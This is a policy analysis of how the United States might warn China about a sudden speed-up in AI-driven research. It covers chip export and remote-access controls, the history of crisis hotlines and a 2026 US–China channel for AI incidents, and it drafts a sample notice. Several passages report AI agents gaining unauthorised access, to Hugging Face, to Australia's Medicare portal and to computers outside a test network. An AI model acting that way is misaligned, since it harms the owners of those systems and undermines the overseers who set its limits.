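In the day 0 timetable, Washington asks its allies for their views on joint measures between days 4 and 10. By then the news is public, and Chinese developers know that AI can do a large share of their research. AI systems need chips to run on, so the more research they do, the more a country's progress depends on how many chips it has. Chinese companies would probably try to buy or rent more computing power at once, and allied governments would have to decide whether to stop them.

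### What allies could do in the first weeks

| Step | Who would have to act | When Chinese developers would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sales of AI chips | The United States (Nvidia, AMD), Taiwan (TSMC) and South Korea (Samsung, SK Hynix) | Over months, as the chips they had planned to add fail to arrive |
| Stop sales and repair of chipmaking machines | The Netherlands (ASML), Japan (Tokyo Electron, Nikon) and the United States (Applied Materials) | After some months for repairs, and a year or more for new machines |
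| End the rental of chips abroad to Chinese companies | Data centre operators in countries such as Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia | The same day |
| Monitor or cap large computing jobs at home | The United States, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Not directly, because this limits the sender's own developers |

Only an end to renting out computing power would affect a Chinese developer much within weeks. IFP had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

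If China lost a third of its computing power overnight, the American advantage would rise from about 10 to 1 to about 15 to 1. If the Chinese developer in the invented case also slowed by a third, the American lead would grow by an extra ten days each month, or two months after six months. A developer that rents most of its chips would lose far more, while one that owns its chips would lose nothing.

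### How slowly allies coordinated after October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The bureau (BIS) is the part of the Commerce Department that writes American export rules. Dutch and Japanese companies sold similar machines, so the American rules could not work for long unless the Netherlands and Japan restricted sales too.

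| Date | Step | Days since the American rules |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2023 | The three governments reach an understanding, but publish no text | 112 |
| 23 July 2023 | Japan's rules take effect | 289 |
| 1 September 2023 | The Dutch rules take effect | 329 |
| 17 October 2023 | The United States revises its own rules | 375 |
| 1 January 2024 | ASML's last licences to ship the newly restricted machines to China run out | 451 |
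| September 2024 | The Dutch take over the licensing of two older ASML machines from Washington | About 700 |

Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes part of the American revision as an apparent attempt to match the Japanese and Dutch lists. So a year after Washington acted, the three governments were still working out which machines the controls should cover.

China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). Chinese factories now have at least 340 machines that print chips with deep-ultraviolet light, one generation behind ASML's best, and more than half arrived after 2023. The Dutch rules were in force by then, so the main problem had shifted from delay to the number of models the rules left out. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker,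 uses such machines to make AI processors for Huawei.

In the invented case, a Chinese developer that learned to double its pace would reach the Americans' day 0 position in three months, less than the 112 days the allies of 2022 took to reach their understanding. By the time the Dutch rules took effect, the American developer would have made more than 21 months of ordinary progress. If the American developer's pace kept doubling every three weeks, it would make more than six years' progress in those 112 days. Such growth is unlikely to last that long, but a few weeks of it would make these timetables useless.

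An official warning might get allies to move faster than they did in 2022, when there was no emergency. But as with the controls on Russia, speed would depend on preparation. For chips, allies would need an agreed list of machines and national rules ready for ministers to sign when needed.

### Controls at the start of December 2026

American policy moved in both directions during 2026. In January the government made it easier for China to buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that is no longer the company's best. Officials now review each licence application on its merits instead of presuming that they will refuse it, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume that American customers receive, and require the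 buyer to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The government also takes 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November Trump suggested Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years.

Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy. A 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention rentals (*BIS Buys a New Toaster*, The National Law Review, 2026). BIS had also advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity. Data centres in Southeast Asia therefore bought Nvidia's chips and sold time on them to Chinese companies.

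On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to end this, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), though the public can still comment on it. Suppliers of advanced chips to any data centre in the world now need an American licence if they know the centre gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that change how they use chips they already own need one too. The same limits apply to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

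The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly the number of calculations a chip makes each second multiplied by the number of bits in each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. These figures are consistent because the newer chips are more than twice as powerful. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model in roughly two months on 2,048 chips about as powerful as the H100, so a cluster just under the limit would have needed more than five months.

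The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected centres. Splitting the chips this way would be a poor way to train one large model, but AI agents running many small experiments don't need their chips in one place. The rule will probably slow training more than it slows automated research, although BIS can also require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk.

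The rule is also slow for the invented case. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, until 17 February 2027, which is half of the American lead in that case. The rule may not survive in court either. BIS now holds that the 2023 rule covered rentals all along, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law.

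The rule requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer's parent company is American. The Commerce Department threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and reduced access to chips. Washington can regulate foreign data centres that use American chips without asking their governments, but it still needs someone local to identify their customers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

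The U.S. rule on remote access to AI technology came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Fear of AI acceleration did not produce the rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a quarrel with China.

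### Where the allies stand

Allies had no comparable joint rule on rentals of computing power, and they were in a dispute with Washington over chipmaking machines. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling and servicing most of the remaining deep-ultraviolet machines in China. The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a larger share of revenue at Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials.

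Even this bill, which is meant to hurry allies, would work slowly. The Senate's version allows 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension, and the House's version allows 240, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a commentary that opposes the bill. Congress may attach it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), an advocate of tighter controls put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at as much as 65%.

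No existing body could settle such disputes in the weeks after a warning. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on goods with military uses, decides by consensus, so Russia, one of its 42 members, can block any decision. The pact on AI supply chains that the United States signed with nine partners in November includes Japan but not the Netherlands, home to the most important maker of chipmaking machines. A group of five governments (the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) would cover most of what matters, though including Taiwan without provoking Beijing further would require an informal arrangement.

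### Time gained and trust lost

Controls imposed with the warning would stop a rush to buy and give Washington something to trade. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), the economist Haishi Li expects the November rule to slow Chinese AI companies by raising their costs, and the consultant Paul Triolo says that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips and that domestic makers can't meet demand. Triolo thinks the shortage could ease from next year, which is a reason to use the leverage while it exists.

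But a government that wanted only to hold China back would do the same. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of having "generalized the concept of national security" when the November rule appeared. The H200 sales make this charge harder to answer, because a government that sells powerful chips for a share of the revenue has trouble explaining why they are now too dangerous to rent.

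Adding controls right after a warning could considerably reduce Beijing's trust in it. In the earlier example, Chinese analysts expected 8 true warnings for every 36 bluffs, so a warning alone raised their belief that the acceleration was real from 10% to 18%. Suppose that half of honest governments would add new controls at once, and that 90% of bluffers would, because they want the longer lead. A warning with controls would then raise that belief only to 11%, compared with 53% for a warning without them. A clever bluffer would delay the controls for a few weeks, so Beijing would also watch how long the restraint lasted.

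Controls may also speed up China's chip industry. Local suppliers' share of Chinese spending on chipmaking machines rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate by the broker Bernstein that Hindustan Times reports. Cutting off sales would give Huawei a protected home market. These drawbacks build up over years and hardly matter over a six-month lead. SMIC can use only about 40% of the chips on each advanced wafer, compared with the usual 80%, and it can't fix that in one winter.

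The same reasoning counts against new controls on chipmaking machines. They would bring almost no benefit in the first six months, take allies longest to agree on and encourage China's toolmakers for years. Ending servicing of machines already in China might also help those toolmakers directly. One lithography veteran expects ASML's machines would then pass to a Chinese competitor, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart.

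Allies would also have to weigh the risk of Chinese retaliation. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips, and in December 2024 it banned exports of gallium and other minerals to the United States in response to chip controls. It has since suspended the ban, and on 24 November it extended the suspension despite the new rule on rentals. So China does not always retaliate quickly. But in this case Xi wanted stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027, and the rule did not come with a request that China slow down.

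### Holding controls back, or trading them

Given these drawbacks, Washington would do better to agree on controls with allies privately and announce none for a fixed period after the warning, perhaps a month, unless orders for chips or rented computing power jumped. Allies could meanwhile ask data centre operators to report large new Chinese customers. If Beijing refused every offer, or theft of the American model came to light, Washington and its allies could impose the controls together. On the earlier estimate, the Americans would give up only about ten days of extra lead by going a month without a complete rental ban.

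Washington should be careful about saying in advance what it would do. A threat to cut off rentals unless China slows down would sound like the coercion that Bohr warned against in 1945. An offer to relax an existing control would be easier for Beijing to accept in public. The two countries set a precedent in 2025, though neither intended to. At the end of September the United States extended its restrictions to companies owned by sanctioned Chinese firms. China announced controls on rare earths ten days later, and by 10 November each side had suspended its measure for a year, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) and the Federal Register (2025). Two rivals can evidently trade controls within six weeks, but Beijing may also have learned that retaliation works. Washington would therefore have to grant relief only in return for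 a Chinese step on AI safety, to avoid rewarding pressure.

Because officials consider each licence separately under the November rule, Washington could offer to license rented chips to a Chinese developer that kept people supervising its automated research and let the data centre check how it used the chips. Those chips are outside China, so a third country might be able to inspect them. A complete ban would push the work onto Chinese chips that no outsider can monitor. However, Washington would be supplying computing power to its rival in exchange for checks that are still immature, so any such licence should start small and expire after a month or two.

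An offer like this would also look one-sided if American developers faced no limits. Washington could require them to report how much computing power their AI agents use for research, and cap it if necessary. A cap on the size of training runs would not address the problem, since growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. If a cap on research use returned the American developer to its old pace and its Chinese competitor's pace had not changed, the lead would stay at six months. If the competitor had doubled its pace, it would catch up in six months, so Washington would need a way to lift the cap quickly.

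A reporting duty costs less and could apply to Chinese and American customers alike. Britain or Japan could impose it on data centres in its territory, and Beijing might trust their figures more than American ones. Those figures would be incomplete, however, because most of the computing power behind American AI research is in the United States. A credible account of that computing power would require American companies to open their records, which no law currently obliges them to do.

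## Hotlines and the US–China channel for AI incidents

At hour 72 of the day 0 timetable, Washington sends its finding to Beijing. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 is a new kind of hotline, a permanent direct link between governments for urgent messages. A hotline gets a message to the right place quickly and leaves little doubt about who sent it, but it can't make the other side reply or believe the message.

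### The link between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October 1962 took nearly twelve hours to reach American officials in readable form. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, recalled handing his urgent cables to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link, which opened on 30 August.

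The link was a pair of teleprinters, one in the Pentagon and one in Moscow, not the red telephone of the films. Each side wrote in its own language, and the other translated. Text left a record, gave leaders time to think, and spared interpreters from having to keep up with an angry conversation. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio route through Tangier.

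Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline sent a test message every hour, often a passage of literature, with the Americans sending on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones. If a line can fail at any moment, hourly tests will find the fault after half an hour on average, while monthly tests would take about two weeks. Testing also keeps trained people at both ends.

Leaders first used the link in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its neighbours. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later recalled that the line ended at the Pentagon and that he had to have it extended to the White House. The two sides exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, in what Israel called a mistake. To keep Moscow from thinking the United States was joining the war, President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin,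 that American aircraft were heading there only to investigate. Two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria.

The link could also carry falsehoods. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, a claim Carter publicly called untrue.

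### Accident notices and the centres that send them

The 1963 memorandum did not say what the two governments had to tell each other, but an agreement of 30 September 1971 did. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each also promised to report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create such a risk, and to announce planned missile launches that would extend beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

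The 1971 agreement covered more than accidents, including strange radar signals that had harmed nobody and planned tests. A duty officer can recognise each of these events when it happens, but cannot recognise a gradual rise in the speed of research in the same way.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened the following April in the State Department and the Soviet defence ministry. Staff work around the clock, mostly exchanging routine notices with set places for facts such as a missile test's date, launch area and expected impact area. Readers know where to find each fact, and translators have little free text to get wrong. Under New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices in the first twelve years, or nearly six a day. Russia stopped sending most of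 these in 2023 after it suspended its part in the treaty, but said it would go on announcing missile tests.

The centres can also carry messages that nobody planned for. A protocol to the 1987 agreement lets either side send other communications "as a display of good will and with a view to building confidence". In 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin agreed that the centres would also handle notices about cyber incidents. Eight days before the 2016 presidential election, American officials used the centres to warn Moscow not to interfere. Outsiders cannot tell whether the warning had any effect.

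Even a correct notice can fail if the government that receives it doesn't pass it to the people who need it. On 25 January 1995 Russian radar crews saw a rocket off Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine, and aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews.

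### Calls that Beijing did not take

Washington and Beijing have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998. It got an early test in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. President Clinton said the bombing was a mistake and tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin, who would not speak to him for a week.

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died, and the damaged EP-3 landed without permission on the Chinese island of Hainan. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, but they did not take his calls. No Chinese diplomat met him until that evening. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, later complained that it was hard to get the Chinese to answer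 the phone when difficult issues arose.

China never publicly explained the unanswered calls. It said the American aircraft had turned into the fighter, and demanded that Washington apologise and stop its surveillance flights. The Americans replied that their aircraft had been in international airspace and that the collision was an accident. Chinese officials probably could not speak until their leaders had settled on a position, and the leaders' information came from the navy that had just lost a pilot. China released the 24 crew members after eleven days, when Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing.

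The two defence ministries opened their own telephone link in 2008, but Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, said in 2021 that American calls on such hotlines had sometimes rung for hours in an empty room.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Washington said the balloon was for spying, while Beijing said it was a civilian airship doing weather research. Immediately after the shootdown, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry said that the American action was irresponsible and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

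Beijing may have refused in 2001 because it did not yet know what to say, but its 2023 refusal was a protest. China had also cancelled several military talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Some Chinese strategists object to crisis lines in principle, because they think a safe way to handle collisions encourages American forces to operate closer to China.

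China has behaved differently when it was worried or had nothing to lose by sending a message. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. Li took both calls, and Milley assured him that no attack was coming. In September 2024, China told the United States in advance that it would test a long-range missile over the Pacific.

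A telephone call on day 0 would require a Chinese official to respond before the leadership had decided its position. A written notice that needs no reply avoids this, because the duty officer only has to acknowledge receipt.

### The official talks on AI

The first official US–China talks devoted to AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Diplomats and White House officials compared their views on risk, and the US side complained about China's misuse of AI. The two governments published separate accounts and announced no agreement. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, compares the meeting to setting up a table.

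On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. The statement was short and would have been hard to verify, but each government knew what the other had said. Little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without another official dialogue (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

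Talks restarted when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On the flight home he said that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". When reporters asked which guardrails, he answered "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke more specifically of a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments had agreed to hold talks, but it mentioned no protocol (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

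Diplomatic and scientific officials handled the 2024 talks, and trade negotiators then took over the subject. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai explains that the trade teams met more often and had a steadier relationship, and predicts that AI talks led by them would lean towards export controls.

Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who leads on trade, met in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. According to Ion (2026), in *Nou acord între SUA și China pentru inteligența artificială*, Bessent had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security, and wanted the two leading AI powers to be more open with each other. A White House fact sheet, released late on Friday 25 September during Xi's state visit, announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and a "bilateral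 communication channel" for incidents.

The two presidents did not sound equally keen. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Three days after the announcement, a Chinese spokesman said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). The channel is one of the few things the two sides can agree on while holding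 these positions.

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They were also setting up a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent afterwards went on television to describe their understanding on military AI.

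### What the two governments have put in writing

| Point | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | In writing: "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | In writing: "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | In writing: risks and benefits of SI | In writing: risks and benefits of AI |
| Channel | In writing: for "SI incidents" | In writing: for "AI-related incidents" |
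| Next exchange | In writing: by November | In writing: in November |
| Exchange of testing practices | In Bessent's prepared speech | Not in the September summary |
| Prompt alerts about a country's own models | In Bessent's prepared speech | Not in the September summary |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's spoken account | State media reported Xi's call for AI to stay under human control |

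The Chinese wording in the first four rows comes from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The US and Chinese texts match closely except in what they call the technology. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement did not use the term. If the words set the channel's scope, a Chinese official could read "SI incidents" as covering only the most advanced systems, whereas "AI-related" incidents would clearly include an old, simple program shutting down a port. The Americans probably mean all AI by "super intelligence", since the administration uses the term that way.

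Bessent gave two different accounts of Shenzhen in one interview. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes both statements. The first would bar a drone from choosing its own target, while the second would allow it if a person had ordered the operation. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both Bessent's words and Xinhua's report, which mentions only that Xi urged cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

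Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference on 20 November but did not describe them. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin did put their position on nuclear war in writing, in a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The statement on military AI may be a real understanding, but an American official who relied on it in a crisis would have no text to show a Chinese colleague who remembered it differently.

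### Whether the Dialogue has met, and who would answer

The Chinese commerce ministry says the first session took place during the September trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). That is why both governments called the November meeting the "next" exchange, although some news reports treated it as the first. The ministry said the meeting was due by the end of November (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

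It is unclear whether that exchange took place. EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date by 17 November. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting would advance the Dialogue, and he reported afterwards that the leaders had held "a robust discussion on trade policy, AI". The US government may count that discussion as the exchange, but no separate session of officials is publicly known to have taken place by the start of December.

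The next opportunity is the G20 summit of large economies at Trump's golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported that the Americans had cut back the summit's agenda. In November, Reuters expected Trump and Xi to hold their fourth meeting of the year there. Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan notes, so any progress would have to come from the Trump–Xi meeting. In early December the public discussion was about whether Putin would attend the summit, according to Gândul's *Trump confirmă participarea Rusiei la summitul G20 de la Miami* (2026).

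Neither government has said who staffs the incident channel, where alerts are received, or what the recipient should do after one arrives. Bessent and He lead the Dialogue, but cabinet ministers cannot monitor the channel continuously. VOA quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

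The US and China may also set up a second line, for military crises. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. The Chinese statement mentioned a memorandum on communication and crisis prevention between the armed forces, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thượng đỉnh Mỹ*. An AI agent's attack on a military network could fall under either line, so the operators of each would need to know about the other.

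Under the day 0 plan, Washington would send the notice at 5 p.m. on a Sunday, which is 6 a.m. on Monday in Beijing in winter, and publish its statement an hour later. If no one staffed the Chinese end of the channel until 9 a.m., Chinese leaders would see the news before their own officials had read the notice.

### Which events would count

The fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. Analysts have suggested possible triggers to VOA, and the events of 2026 show how much the choice matters. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, the China specialist at Brookings, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic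 harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI.

| Event | Triolo's trigger | Chan's trigger | Sisson's categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal | No, because the portal is in neither country | No | Yes |
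| An agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research at one American developer doubles in speed | No | No | Only if the models also misbehaved |

The table is stricter than the analysts were, since they were giving likely examples, not definitions. It still shows the problem with any single rule. Chan's trigger would have produced hardly any messages in 2026, and a hotline that nobody uses tends to decay. Sisson's categories could produce far too many, since developers see unexpected behaviour constantly and neither government would want to tell the other about all of it.

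In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* essay summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If a Chinese agent broke into an American power company and Beijing sent no notice, Washington would have to guess whether China had launched the attack, had decided that the incident fell below the threshold for reporting, or had not noticed it.

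A government may not notice an incident. Triolo points out that each government would first need its own developers to report serious incidents, which in the United States is still mostly voluntary. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, Washington could not have sent an alert about the June break-in before OpenAI found it in August, however well the channel worked.

### Whether the channel could carry an acceleration notice

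An acceleration notice falls outside the channel's declared subject, because nothing has happened that would count as an incident under either text. The Dialogue fits better because it covers the risks and benefits of AI in general. But it meets every few months at best, and the Americans in the invented case are only six months ahead.

The published texts don't forbid other uses of the channel. The bigger danger is that Chinese officials would misread the message. If the first message ever sent on an emergency line reported that American AI research had doubled in speed, the duty officer might reasonably assume there was an emergency. He might suspect that the Americans had lost control of a system and were admitting it in stages. Routine weekly messages on the line would make this mistake much less likely.

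According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the US–China relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. This counts against ambitious uses of the channel, but a notice that asks for nothing is about as modest as a message on this subject can be. McGuire also thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

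Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the easiest step for the two governments to take soon is to compare how each sees the risks. If Chinese officials had already explained in the Dialogue what they thought automated research could do, American officials would know before sending a notice whether the news was likely to frighten the Chinese side.

If Bessent delivered the warning as one of the Dialogue's leaders, it would look like another move in the trade talks. He negotiates tariffs with Bessent, whose department helped write November's rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. On 20 November Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said that the United States "must stay ahead". But the two men know each other, He takes Bessent's calls, and both report to their presidents. Technical staff on both sides could send the notice in writing, and Bessent could then phone He to confirm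 that it was genuine.

The 1987 protocol suggests a simple fix. The two governments could add one sentence that lets either side choose to send messages that are not about incidents, without admitting any duty to do so. Beijing would not have to accept that AI acceleration is dangerous, and Washington would not have to promise to report it. The sentence would fit naturally in the action plan for stable relations that Trump and Xi agreed to draw up in Shenzhen, according to San Luis 24's *Xi, Trump y Putin se reunieron en la cumbre de APEC*.

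Such a clause would have little value if nobody used the channel before day 0, so each side could send a short form every month, even with nothing to report. The form could give the number of serious incidents and one agreed figure for each country's leading developers, such as the share of research tasks that AI does while humans only supervise. American developers are not yet required to supply that figure, so Washington could begin with what they publish. After some months, either side could report an acceleration as a change in a figure the other already knew, and a missing form would be a reason to ask why.

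### What the message might contain

Chan thinks cooperation could start with sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. Triolo says whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well it protects the information sent through it. Both points favour a short notice that would do little damage if it leaked. For the invented case, it might look like this.

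| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Type of message | Report of a trend. No incident has occurred, and this message calls for no emergency action. |
| Finding | AI systems have probably doubled the pace of research at one American developer within the past three months. |
| Uncertainty | The pace may have risen by as little as 1.3 times or as much as 3 times. |
| Basis | The share of research tasks that AI completes under human supervision, and the growth in test scores of successive models. |
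| Human control | People still set the research goals and supervise the work. |
| Behaviour to look for | In tests, some agents tried to reach computers outside the test network. Other developers may see this in their own systems. |
| Effects abroad | The United States knows of no effect on Chinese systems. |
| Sealed evidence | A code for a document that the United States will open on a stated date. |
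| Next message | A confirmation or correction within seven days, or at once if an incident occurs. |
| Reply | Please confirm receipt. The duty officer will take questions at any hour. |

The first field matters most because it tells an officer on duty at 6 a.m. that he need not wake anyone to prepare for an attack. He should still pass the message up at once. The two sides would need to agree beforehand who gets it next, or it could go no further, as happened with Norway's letter in 1995. The line on human control must be true when the message goes out. If the agency has only the developer's word for it, the notice should say so, because a false assurance would undermine trust in every later message.

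The form omits details that would help a thief or a saboteur, and it contains no request. Washington should make its offer of a matching promise on human supervision separately, perhaps in Bessent's call to He. Beijing could then accept the facts and reject the offer, or take a week to consider the offer while its technical staff began asking questions about the facts.

The same form would work in the other direction. If a laboratory in Hangzhou doubled its pace, Beijing could fill it in, and American officials would have trouble dismissing the warning as propaganda because they had used the same format themselves. They would still want to check the contents, and could start the same day on some parts of the form, such as the behaviour to look for, by testing American models.

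## Unofficial dialogues and third countries as messengers

Washington could ask a retired diplomat, a scientist or another government to pass the day 0 finding to Beijing. If the estimate turned out to be wrong, the White House could say the messenger had acted independently. A Chinese official could also question a private visitor without appearing to accept a request from the United States. Beijing may trust the messenger more than it trusts Washington, and a scientist can argue about the evidence, which a diplomat with a prepared text usually cannot.

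A message that Washington can disown is a weak signal, because Washington risks almost nothing by sending it. Messages also lose detail as people repeat them. Suppose a message includes the range of the estimate, an assurance that people supervise the work, and a promise of a correction, and each has an independent 80% chance of surviving each retelling. All three would survive one retelling about half the time, and two retellings about a quarter of the time. A written note avoids this loss but is harder to disown.

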